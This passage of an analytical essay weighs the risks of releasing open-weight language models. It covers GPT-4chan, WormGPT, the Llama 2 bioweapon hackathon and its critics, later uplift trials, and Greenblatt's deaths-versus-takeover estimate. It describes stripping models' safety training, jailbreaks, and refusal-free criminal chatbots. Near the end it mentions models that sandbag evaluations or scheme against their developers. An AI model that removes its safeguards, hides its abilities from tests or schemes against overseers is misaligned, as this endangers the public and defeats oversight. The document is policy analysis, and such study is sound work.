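Kilcher described the project as a prank and asked critics for one concrete instance of harm, or a likely one that GPT-2 or GPT-J could not have caused. The Gradient's reviewer replied that a model already tuned to produce hate speech saves an attacker work, and that Kilcher could have shared it with researchers on request. Os Keyes of the University of Washington thought it absurd to wait for damage that anyone could foresee. Kilcher's comparison is a reasonable use of marginal risk, but it mostly shifts the question to whether EleutherAI was right to publish GPT-J a year earlier. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont,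 told him that GPT-3's guardrails would have stopped him from using it to build such a bot. If Cramer was right, the restrictions that EleutherAI compared to security theatre would have stopped Kilcher.

The bots flooded one board that was already full of such posts, and users soon worked out that they were talking to a machine. Kilcher said that the model was hard to direct at a chosen target. Other people could still have done more harm with it, and there is no record of how it was used after its 1,400 downloads.

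WormGPT was a more serious attempt to help criminals. Its developer launched it in June 2023 as a chatbot that would write malware and scam emails without refusing as ChatGPT did. SOCRadar, a security company, found a forum thread in which the developer told a potential buyer that the service ran on GPT-J, with extra training data about malware. The claim comes from a seller on a criminal forum, but he had little reason to invent it, since a free, two-year-old model was unlikely to impress buyers.

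The Telegram channel advertising WormGPT gained more than 5,000 subscribers in a week, according to *WormGPT Cybercriminals AI Tool Gained Over 5000 Subscribers in Just a Week* (2023). That figure doesn't show how many people paid for the service or whether any attacks succeeded. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that by August customers were trying to make ransomware with it, and the developer, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, had started adding restrictions. He closed the service on 8 August, after more than a hundred news outlets had written about it. Others kept using the name, and LevelBlue, another security company, could not establish whether an advertised second version was real.

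Kilcher and the maker of WormGPT were individuals who could adapt a model but probably lacked the means to train GPT-J from scratch. Publishing the weights helped people like them in a way that the GPT-3 paper had not. But the documented harm is small, which is consistent with EleutherAI's guess that most of the danger would come from richer groups. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that GPT-J was not good enough to help criminals much.

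Later services used better models. The Decoder's *Cybercriminals are upgrading WormGPT with new AI models* describes one that runs on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and another that jailbreaks xAI's Grok through its online service. So a criminal who wanted a chatbot without refusals did not always need a model's weights.

### What researchers did with the weights

Black and colleagues cited seven papers, made possible by earlier public releases, on the limits and ethics of language models. In one, Meng and colleagues found where a model stores particular facts and edited its weights to change those facts. Nobody can do this through an ordinary online service. Leahy calls this line of work one of the best uses of GPT-J, and says that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, did experiments on GPT-Neo.

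Not all seven papers are good evidence for EleutherAI's releases. The logit lens, a method for reading a model's provisional guess at the next word at each stage of its computation, was first used on OpenAI's GPT-2. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, requires only the model's outputs. Kilcher also used it to claim that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3. The Gradient's reviewer pointed out that both models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, so fine-tuning on 4chan had probably just made the answers more random.

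Some alignment researchers asked Leahy why GPT-2 was not enough, and challenged him to name three experiments that needed a larger model. He thought this missed the point, because people who work with a large model learn things they would not have thought to look for. His claim is difficult to test, but it fairly describes much of the early interpretability research.

Other findings depended on the open training data. Razeghi and colleagues compared how often particular sums appear in the Pile with how well GPT-J could do them, and found a strong correlation, which suggests that the model had partly memorised its arithmetic. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the same check on GPT-3, because its training data was private. In 2023 EleutherAI released more detail about training with Pythia, a set of models for studying how training works. It published copies of the models saved during training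 and the order in which the models had seen their data.

EleutherAI is now a nonprofit institute with 15 staff. It reports more than 200 papers from its research, many of them unrelated to safety, and more than 100 million downloads of its models. It published GPT-J without any safeguards, but some of its current research is on safeguards that still work after someone fine-tunes an open-weight model. That research includes a 2025 study of filtering dangerous material out of training data.

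Safety researchers now routinely use open weights from other developers. Much interpretability work has used GPT-2 and Meta's Llama models. After the first Llama weights came out in 2023, students and hobbyists began trying alignment methods that few people outside the large laboratories had been able to use. A laboratory can do similar work on its own closed models, but outsiders can check the results more easily when the models are open.

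The research claim has held up better than EleutherAI's other two arguments. Outsiders did use the weights, and interpretability researchers usually had no substitute for them. It is less clear that this work has made advanced AI safer, as it would have to do to make up for any time lost to faster AI progress.

### Leahy's later position

When GPT-NeoX-20B came out, Leahy acknowledged in a statement published by CoreWeave that people could already use such models for spam and for faking grassroots support, but he thought the benefits to safety research were greater. Later in 2022 he said he still didn't think releasing GPT-J had been a mistake, but he accepted that it might have been and did not consider that view insane. He also strongly disagreed with open-source groups that wanted to publish everything.

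By then Leahy had started Conjecture, an alignment company that keeps its research private unless it decides that publishing is safe, because, he explained, nobody can take back what has been released. In 2024 he and four co-authors wrote *The Compendium*, a book-length case that AI could cause human extinction. Prometheus Root's *Connor Leahy*, an unofficial profile, presents him as a leading voice for the view that developers should stop building more powerful AI. That view is very different from giving away copies of GPT-3, but he can hold it without regretting GPT-J. In 2021 he argued that models of that size were too weak to be catastrophic, but his argument didn't extend to later models.

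## The Llama 2 experiment on pandemic viruses

In early 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. Within weeks someone leaked the files, and vetting applicants no longer kept the models from anyone who wanted to download them. Kapoor and colleagues recount that two American senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive with concerns about how the company had handled the release.

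That July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. Unlike GPT-2 and EleutherAI's models, Llama 2 came in a version fine-tuned for safety, which refused many harmful requests. Other people soon removed the safety training, in one case for about $200, whereas training the original model had cost millions of dollars.

In October 2023, researchers mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, reported an experiment on what this could mean for biological weapons. Their paper, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), became one of the most disputed pieces of evidence in the argument over open weights.

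### The hackathon

Gopal and colleagues recruited 17 people from the Boston area for a hackathon. Some knew no biology and others were graduate students in synthetic biology, but none specialised in virology. Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2 side by side. The one the researchers called "Base" was Meta's chat version with its safety fine-tuning intact, so it was not a base model in the sense used so far. The other, "Spicy", was a version whose refusals someone had already removed and which the researchers had also trained on published virology papers.

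Participants had to play bioterrorists who were open about their aims, and to find out how to obtain the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to it, and they estimated a 95 per cent chance, approximately, that it would fail to spread today. Participants had between one and three hours and could search the web for papers that the models suggested.

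The researchers told participants to be open about the purpose of their questions, which a real attacker would probably hide. They wanted to know what would happen to a future model with excellent safeguards. No such model existed, but Llama 2 refused almost every openly malicious request. If participants made only such requests, Llama 2 would behave much like a model that nobody could fool, and the Spicy version would show what was left of those safeguards once the public had the weights.

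To score the results, the researchers privately worked out several routes to the virus and listed the key facts a person would need for each. They then marked which of these facts the participants had obtained in the chat logs. They did not publish the list.

Eleven of the 17 participants asked only openly malicious questions. Meta's version almost always refused, and after one refusal it often turned down more innocent follow-up questions too. The Spicy version nearly always tried to help, sometimes after a remark about ethics. Nobody gathered all the facts for any route, although one person came very close. All but one participant found the Spicy version much more helpful. The researchers also asked the Spicy version for each fact that no participant had obtained, and it supplied the answer every time.

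The researchers also found that the Spicy version could take a user through the easiest route in about 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise its mistakes and ignore them. A person who can spot a model's errors about virology already knows a good deal of virology, which makes the finding less alarming. The participants mostly could not spot the errors, and they lost a lot of time to invented facts and references.

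Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses, though they did not claim that Llama 2 itself was too dangerous to publish. They proposed making developers who publish weights liable for catastrophes.

### 1a3orn's critique

The hackathon compared two versions of one model, so it can show how much information Llama 2's refusals blocked. No group of participants worked with a search engine alone, so the results don't measure how much either version helps beyond what a search engine provides.

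The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) made this the centre of *Propaganda or Science*, a long critique on LessWrong. 1a3orn argued that anyone who wants to ban open-weight models because of biological weapons has to show at least two things. The first, which 1a3orn called the principle of substitution, is that the models provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere. A model that explains how to make gunpowder adds nothing, because an encyclopedia explains it too. The second, the blocker principle, is that a lack of such information is a large part of what stops attackers. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would do little good.

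1a3orn illustrated the blocker principle with a calculation. If practical obstacles make up 99.9 per cent of the difficulty of building a biological weapon and missing knowledge makes up 0.1 per cent, then a language model can remove at most 0.1 per cent of the difficulty. This assumes that obstacles add up, like hours of work. The result is different if an attacker has to get past each obstacle in turn. Suppose, with invented figures, that a would-be attacker has a 10 per cent chance of working out what to do and then a 1 per cent chance of managing it in practice. The overall chance is 0.1 per cent. A language model that completely solved the first problem would raise it to 1 per cent, ten times as high, even though the practical problem is harder. The blocker principle is sound, but knowledge can matter a great deal without being the biggest obstacle.

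1a3orn illustrated why the missing control group mattered by imagining a world in which good search engines had arrived only in 2020. Researchers there could have run the same kind of hackathon and shown that search engines helped people find alarming facts about viruses, but few readers would have concluded that search engines should be illegal.

Much of the critique was about where policy papers got their evidence. 1a3orn checked every citation on biological risk in the paper by Seger and colleagues, which had argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish. Some citations led to statements by AI companies. Anthropic, for example, had reported that experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models and that the models' help to attackers was probably small but growing quickly, but it had not published the data. Another led to an overview essay whose author left open whether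 language models were better than search engines at teaching such material.

The only experiment that 1a3orn found by following the citations was a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. It had no control group either. Seger and colleagues, the overview essay and at least two other policy documents cited it. Because these documents also cited one another, a reader could easily think that there were several independent findings. Some of the people who ran the exercise also ran the Llama 2 hackathon.

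1a3orn also pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk, had funded many of the organisations involved, and suggested it might be getting the conclusions it wanted. This is the weakest part of the critique, and the point about the control group doesn't depend on it. A funder worried about a danger will naturally pay people to study it, and a commenter noted that the same foundation had supported research arguing that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk. 1a3orn later made the critique's ending more tentative.

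### The replies

One of the study's authors replied in the comments, conceding that a control group with only a search engine would have made the work substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed including one and decided against it. The author agreed that without one, nobody could infer from the study that the open-weight models of 2023 significantly raised the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts.

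The author did not concede the point about future models. In the author's view, people use language models because they are like cheap experts who can be asked anything, and pointing out that the same information exists somewhere in the scientific literature overlooks this. A newcomer to a laboratory mostly asks practical questions that a senior student can answer, and a good model could answer them too. The author asked whether people who thought models would be useless for weapons would also bet that models would barely affect ordinary biology over the next three to ten years.

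The author also thought that companies offering closed models could remove a significant part of the risk by checking who their customers are and refusing openly dangerous questions. 1a3orn replied that if the danger lies in ordinary laboratory questions, keeping weights private would protect very little, since a closed model would also answer an attacker's questions because they sound innocent. Neither gave evidence on how many attackers customer checks would stop, and a large part of the case for keeping weights private depends on that number.

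Much of the anger in the discussion came from confusion about which models people meant. Seger and colleagues had stated in a footnote that they did not consider existing models too risky to publish. One commenter complained that supporters of open weights kept attacking a claim about current models that nobody serious had made. Another pointed out that a researcher on the Llama 2 study had asserted that same week that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth. The second commenter also noted that safety researchers could not say which future models they would allow people to publish, and thought this uncertainty explained much of the opposition. 1a3orn considered the hackathon irrelevant to claims about future models, because a forecast needs an argument about where capabilities are going, and a test of 17 people using Llama 2 could not provide one.

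Jeff Kaufman, who worked with some of the authors at SecureBio, made a similar criticism from a more sympathetic position. In his personal post *Public Weights?* (2023), he wrote that the researchers had not decided whether they were arguing that publishing weights lets other people remove a model's safeguards, or that current models without safeguards already help people towards causing a pandemic. Kaufman thought the study demonstrated the first claim well, but that the researchers could have shown it by asking the model some questions themselves. In his view, the hackathon only made sense as a test of the second claim, which required a comparison group without a language model. He guessed that such a group would have done quite a bit worse, though a prediction market gave that result a 17 per cent chance.

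Kaufman's distinction explains how people could read the same paper so differently. The claim about safeguards was enough for readers who already believed that future models would be dangerous. Those who doubted this were more interested in how much current models help, and the study offered them little on that question.

Secrecy made the dispute harder to settle. A SecureBio employee wrote in the comments that people who work on biological risk usually base their views partly on examples they consider too dangerous to share. The employee acknowledged that this makes it harder to find the truth, because outsiders can't correct someone who has misunderstood a secret example. 1a3orn accepted the problem but thought that an organisation asking for laws on the basis of secret evidence should be especially careful with the evidence it does publish, and should pay informed critics to work with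 it.

The researchers had good reason to keep their list of key facts secret, though outsiders cannot check the scoring without it. They could still have included a control group by giving some participants only a search engine, scoring them against the same list and publishing only the totals.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Four months after the hackathon paper, Kapoor and colleagues published their six-step procedure for assessing marginal risk. The analyst works out how much risk and protection exist without open models before asking what the models change. For example, spam filters catch many scam emails whether a person or a machine wrote them, so a model that writes convincing scams adds less risk than its output alone would suggest. The hackathon study was one of those that Kapoor and colleagues judged incomplete.

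| Step | What the analyst has to do | Verdict on the hackathon study |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Say who might cause the harm, with what resources, and how | Complete. The threat is untrained people obtaining a pandemic virus |
| Existing risk | Describe how serious the danger is without open models | Missing |
| Existing defences | Describe what already stops attackers, and how well it works | Partial. The researchers mention immunity and the shortage of skilled people, but not controls on buying materials |
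| Evidence of marginal risk | Compare open models with the internet, and with closed models that people jailbreak or fine-tune | Missing |
| Ease of defence | Ask how defences could adapt to the new risk | Missing. The researchers propose liability and insurance without evidence that these would work |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | State what the analysis takes for granted, including how fast models will improve | Missing |

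1a3orn's search-engine test would not have compared Llama 2 with closed models. The hackathon team reported that Meta's version of Llama 2 had the same knowledge as the Spicy version, and that it could be extracted with a laborious jailbreak. If the closed models of 2023 were equally easy to jailbreak, publishing weights saved an attacker some effort and added little else.

Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but that it cannot by itself show that open models increase the risk. They also acknowledged that their procedure does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

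The procedure requires evidence that is very hard to get in this field. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer, for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. That makes it difficult to estimate the existing risk, or to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people. Even the best possible study could therefore fall short on the second step. Developers still have to decide whether to publish without knowing the marginal risk, and missing evidence doesn't show that the risk is low. Researchers can, however, run the comparison in the fourth step whenever they have the money and participants.

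### Trials with a control group

RAND, an American research institute, published such a comparison in January 2024. It asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, randomly assigning some to use only the internet and others to use a language model as well. Experts judged how viable the plans were. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.64. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 per cent of the time. The result is some evidence against a very large effect, but 15 teams are too few to rule out a moderate one, and the models dated from summer 2023.

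By 2025 the results for planning on paper had begun to change. Gupta and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trial of its closed model Claude Opus 4, participants with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. However, such company trials were very small, often with eight to ten participants.

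SecureBio's researchers had left out the control group in 2023, but SecureBio later worked with the company Scale AI on a larger study that included one. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them difficult problems to solve on a computer. Some could use several leading language models, while the others had only the ordinary internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

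The novices without AI answered about 5 per cent of the questions correctly, and those with AI about 17 per cent, or roughly 3.4 times as many. The researchers' headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Language models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

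AI gave no advantage on one task. The researchers had given all participants the scientific paper the task was based on, and those without AI scored slightly higher, 0.582 against 0.534. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was because nobody had to search for the key source. If so, much of a model's help lies in finding and combining published work, which is close to the argument made in the Llama 2 study. The evidence is thin, because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions and some of the models refused to help.

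Answering questions on a screen is very different from working with living material. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The other half could use the internet but not AI.

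Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This is a weak negative result because so few people succeeded in either group. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the figures are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

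Other measurements from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. The researchers later combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the participants with AI found it less useful as the weeks went by, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

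These two trials bear on different parts of 1a3orn's critique. The principle of substitution is about whether people could get the same help elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues' control group had the whole internet and did far worse than the group with AI, so search engines were no longer an adequate substitute by 2025, at least for difficult questions with definite answers. The blocker principle is about whether knowledge is what holds people back. In the laboratory, almost everyone failed with or without AI, even though the researchers had supplied the equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. That supports the view that practical skill is a serious obstacle for novices, but it does not show that the obstacle will last, since the trial used models from mid-2025 and people who had received four hours of training in using them.

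In a much larger study of written plans, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon asked 527 teams of non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some teams had only a search engine, some also had a model that had not yet been released, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. In every field, the model's instructions were sometimes as good as an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons.

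These results should not be ranked against each other because they don't all measure the same thing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends keeping written, computer-based and laboratory studies apart, and reporting results separately for different kinds of attacker. Nearly all the trials recruited novices, but most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about people with training, such as a disgruntled researcher who already has laboratory skills and needs help with only a few steps. Trials with novices provide very little evidence about such people.

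Another limitation of the trials is that Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues name only closed models. The results are still relevant to open-weight models, because the best of these have probably caught up with the closed models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues tested models without safety filters, much as an attacker would use downloaded weights.

Releasing weights without safeguards adds less risk if the safeguards on closed models barely hinder users. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with those safeguards. But these participants were answering test questions and had no reason to announce a plan to kill people, which the hackathon's participants did. Developers have also strengthened their safeguards since then, which makes closed models harder to misuse and so increases the risk that publishing weights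 adds.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared two open-weight models directly. It tested with 20 participants whether Beam, the American company's first open-weight model, gave more help than Kimi K3, a Chinese model that people could already download. The difference was not statistically significant, though a trial this small could have missed all but a very large one. This is close to the comparison a developer needs before publishing a model, but it leaves out any risk that Kimi K3 had already added.

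## An estimate of lives lost against takeover risk reduced

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025, it seemed likely that other companies, including some that publish weights, would soon have models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, published that June, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research roughly estimated that releasing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation (Greenblatt, 2025). He still thought releasing them would probably do more good than harm, because it would help people prevent a much larger disaster.

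That disaster is AI takeover, his term for loss of control. He put the chance of takeover at roughly 30 per cent and expected AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, averaging over good and bad outcomes. He advised people who worry most about takeover not to campaign for or against these releases.

### Where the 100,000 deaths come from

An expected number of deaths is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. In most years nobody would die. Nearly all of the 100,000 comes from a small chance that someone uses a model to start a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. Greenblatt thought open-weight models at this level would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year.

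If the annual chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people rises by exactly 0.1 percentage points, the expected toll is 30,000 deaths a year. For the toll to reach 100,000, the chance would have to rise by about 0.33 points, or one extra pandemic every 300 years. A rise of 0.1 points would also be enough if the pandemics killed 100 million people on average. That would be the average if, for example, nine out of ten killed 30 million and the tenth killed 730 million. Greenblatt did not give a breakdown like this, but he said that much of the risk comes from rare, extreme events. He also worried that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings seem to in the United States.

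Vasco Grilo, commenting on the post, compared the estimate with past deaths from epidemics and pandemics, which he calculated had killed an average of 0.0287 per cent of the world's population a year between 1900 and 2023. For the population of 2025, that comes to 2.36 million deaths a year, so another 100,000 would be an increase of about 4 per cent. Grilo had little idea whether this was too high or too low, and asked whether anyone had modelled the question. Greenblatt replied that formal models based on expert surveys existed, but he thought they were not yet public. Outsiders therefore could not check his belief that relevant experts would give similar figures.

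The estimate compares a world in which developers publish models of this kind with one in which nobody does and closed models have strong safeguards against helping with biological weapons. A single release could add much less risk, because comparable weights may already be online or the safeguards on closed models may be easy to get around. Greenblatt was not sure that the existing safeguards were good enough.

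He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million to cover the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights could match this, since publishing a model would have to raise GDP by about 0.1 to 1 per cent more than offering it as a closed service. His later estimates support this doubt. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt put the annual revenue of general-purpose AI at around $100 billion and guessed that its effect on GDP was perhaps three times as large. That implies about $300 billion a year from all such AI, open and closed, and only part of it can be due to some models being open.

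### How much takeover risk would release have to remove?

Greenblatt therefore argued for release mainly because it could reduce the risk of takeover. Published weights help outside safety researchers. They also give the public a better idea of what AI can do, which might make it harder for a small group to use AI to seize power. However, outsiders can also use the weights to make AI more capable. More speculatively, free models might slow progress by cutting the profits of the biggest AI companies, which would then attract less investment.

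He did not say how large the net benefit would be. This break-even calculation uses his figures but is not his. If AI kills a fifth of 8 billion people in expectation, that is 1.6 billion deaths. One year of open release causes 100,000 deaths, so it breaks even if it reduces the 1.6 billion by one part in 16,000, which would lower the expected share of humanity killed from 20 per cent to 19.99875 per cent.

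| Share of humanity AI is expected to kill | Expected deaths | Cut that offsets one year of release | Cut that offsets five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.6 billion | 1 part in 16,000 | 1 part in 3,200 |
| 1 per cent | 80 million | 1 part in 800 | 1 part in 160 |
| 0.1 per cent | 8 million | 1 part in 80 | 1 part in 16 |

The arithmetic that makes release look easy to justify can also count against it. Suppose that extra safety research lowers the danger by 1.0 per cent, while faster progress and wider access raise it by 1.1 per cent. Release then makes takeover deaths 0.1 per cent more likely, which is 1.6 million expected deaths, or 16 times the yearly toll from biological weapons. Nobody can measure effects this small on a disaster that has not happened. For anyone who accepts Greenblatt's view of the danger, whether release is justified depends almost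 entirely on whether it lowers takeover risk at all, and hardly on the 100,000 deaths from biological weapons.

Greenblatt thought release probably does lower the risk, but he said he would not fully justify this because it depends on difficult judgements about the value of the extra research and public awareness. He said the benefit would be substantially smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. If he trusted governments and companies to handle later risks competently, he would probably not think the reduction in risk justified the lives lost.

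### Objections

One commenter thought that Greenblatt had overestimated the help to safety research. DeepSeek had published the weights of two very large models, V3 and R1, but safety researchers had barely used either and worked with much smaller ones, such as a version of R1 with 8 billion parameters. Developers could therefore preserve most of the benefit to research by publishing only their small models, which would take longer to become dangerous. They would also lose less business by removing biology from the training data of small models, because customers mostly prefer the large ones.

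People who replied expected researchers to move to bigger models as the tools for handling them improved, and pointed out that some already used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They also agreed that this was quite uncertain and that further open models might hardly matter. The objection is stronger than the break-even figures suggest, because those figures compare publishing a model with publishing nothing, whereas the commenter proposed an alternative that might keep most of the research benefit with far fewer deaths. That alternative would do less for public awareness, since small models do not show people what the best AI can do.

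Someone else doubted that there were enough bioterrorists to matter. The security writer Bruce Schneier once held a contest for imagined terrorist plots, and entrants proposed many ways to do great damage cheaply, yet real terrorists rarely attempt them. Transformer makes a related point about skill, noting that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

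Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of bioterrorists reduces the risk substantially, but said it was hard to be confident that there would not be a few slightly competent attempts, which is all his low probabilities require. The doctorates show that very few people with the knowledge want to use it for bioterrorism. That is less reassuring if a model gives similar knowledge to millions of other people, because even a tiny share of them could be several attackers.

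Another commenter raised the danger from weaker states such as North Korea, which probably cannot build a leading model from scratch but might be able to fine-tune one on a large scale, for weapons or other purposes. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* raises the same concern about Iran and Russia. Greenblatt based his estimate on terrorists, so harm by states would add to it. Anthropic argued in July 2026 that it does not matter whether the developer published the weights when authoritarian governments use AI for military power or repression. It added that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. This is a good point about China, which can train its own models, but it does not apply to a country that can only download them.

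The same commenter suspected that pandemics make societies worse at thinking. If so, a wave of attacks could leave governments less able to deal with advanced AI at a critical time and undo some of the benefit Greenblatt hoped public awareness would bring.

The objection closest to his own concerns was that a dangerous model might hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly in its developer's tests, known as sandbagging. The developer would then publish it, and copies could spread out of anyone's control. The commenter who raised this thought such a model could fool current tests fairly easily.

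In April 2026 Greenblatt put the chance that the best AI systems inside companies were scheming against their developers, in a moderately coherent way, at about 0.5 per cent, and expected it to be several times higher by the end of the year. Suppose a published model had a 0.5 per cent chance of being a schemer, and one in 400 releases of a scheming model led to human extinction. The expected toll of releasing the model would be 100,000 deaths, as many as from a year of biological attacks. The one-in-400 figure is invented, and open-weight models are weaker than the systems Greenblatt had in mind. But even a very small chance of extinction could cancel out a very small research benefit.

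### Whether to campaign against open weights

Greenblatt declined to campaign for release, which he called "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He thought a company publishing such a model would be acting aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate party, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

He also thought that people focused on takeover should not campaign against these releases by lobbying, writing opinion pieces, organising laboratory staff or running social media campaigns. He did not count merely saying that a release was unacceptably dangerous as campaigning. He argued that release was probably good on balance from their point of view, and that open weights have many supporters, so fighting them would have significant downsides. One commenter showed what such a fight might be like by comparing warnings about open weights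 to past attempts to restrict encryption and noting that the companies issuing the warnings sell closed models.

Greenblatt opposed asking companies to adopt a rule against publishing models that substantially help amateurs to make weapons. But if a company had already promised not to publish such models, he wanted people to hold it to that promise. He also wanted them to criticise poor testing and misleading statements about danger. Holding companies to their promises could discourage them from making any. Greenblatt partly guarded against this by saying that every developer should test for the danger and take serious steps to reduce it.

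Those steps include removing virology from the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk to a half or a third, from 100,000 expected deaths a year to between 33,000 and 50,000. He had higher hopes for checks by companies that make DNA to order. He thought they could remove most of the risk from amateurs by screening orders with better software and verifying their customers' identities.

Some people oppose early releases to set a precedent for later ones, as Buck Shlegeris did with Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2. Greenblatt did not find this reasoning very convincing, because campaigners would be starting a large fight over a demand they only half believed in, for a doubtful gain. His objection is stronger against a public campaign than against Shlegeris's private conversation, which made no enemies. Another commenter thought early opposition could help in a different way, because people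 who call a release a terrible idea beforehand will have more credibility if it goes wrong.

Most safety organisations seem to have acted in line with Greenblatt's advice. In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most had stayed quietly neutral and that none he knew of had made the issue central to its work. A few had proposed policies that would rule out some open-weight models as a side effect. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came closer to direct opposition when he told Canadian MPs that publishing ever more capable models indefinitely could make the world unstable, according to openparliament.ca. He also wanted developers to publish every model that did not pose such risks.

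Alexander was neutral for different reasons. He expected open weights to become unsustainable even without a campaign against them. He thought governments rarely prepare for disasters but react strongly after a small one, so a few costly hacks or a minor AI-assisted attack would bring a ban. He also thought that campaigning earlier would use up the safety movement's political influence and still fail. He was probably right about the strength of the opposition, since more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, had just signed a letter in favour of open weights.

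Alexander's case for waiting is weaker. He was reassured that the median biological attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed nobody, and he expected AI to make attacks twice as deadly long before it made them a thousand times as deadly. But if most of the expected deaths come from rare pandemics, as Greenblatt thinks, we can learn little about them from the typical attack. Alexander admitted that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. A ban would also come too late for copies already downloaded.

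### Have open-weight models crossed Greenblatt's thresholds?

Greenblatt named three abilities that would probably make releasing a model harmful on balance. One was speeding up AI research significantly, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. Another was autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to keep itself running, spread and adjust to obstacles without human help. The last was speeding up research on new biological weapons, as opposed to helping amateurs make known ones, though he was less certain about this than about AI research. He would also oppose a release that revealed important new training methods to rivals.

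Open-weight models can probably now give amateurs significant help, which is the lower level of capability that Greenblatt's estimate started from. In April 2026 he thought that the best models, without their safeguards, probably gave serious help to would-be bioterrorists who knew little biology but were very good at using language models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that it was perhaps three to five months behind the best closed or American models. That would make it roughly as capable as the closed models of the spring, although a general comparison may not hold for biology. In April Greenblatt also doubted that publicly released models, with the safeguards they had, had more than doubled the risk of bioterrorism. He gave no death toll for the starting level, so this does not confirm or contradict his figure of 100,000.

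**AI research.** Even the best closed models were below this threshold in Greenblatt's April estimates. He estimated that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive, but made AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because it also depends on computing power and other kinds of work. He attributed perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of that progress to algorithms. If the whole gain came through algorithms, they were improving about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as they would have without AI. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model that month, he raised his productivity estimate for Anthropic's engineers to 1.75 times and put overall progress at about 1.2 times as fast.

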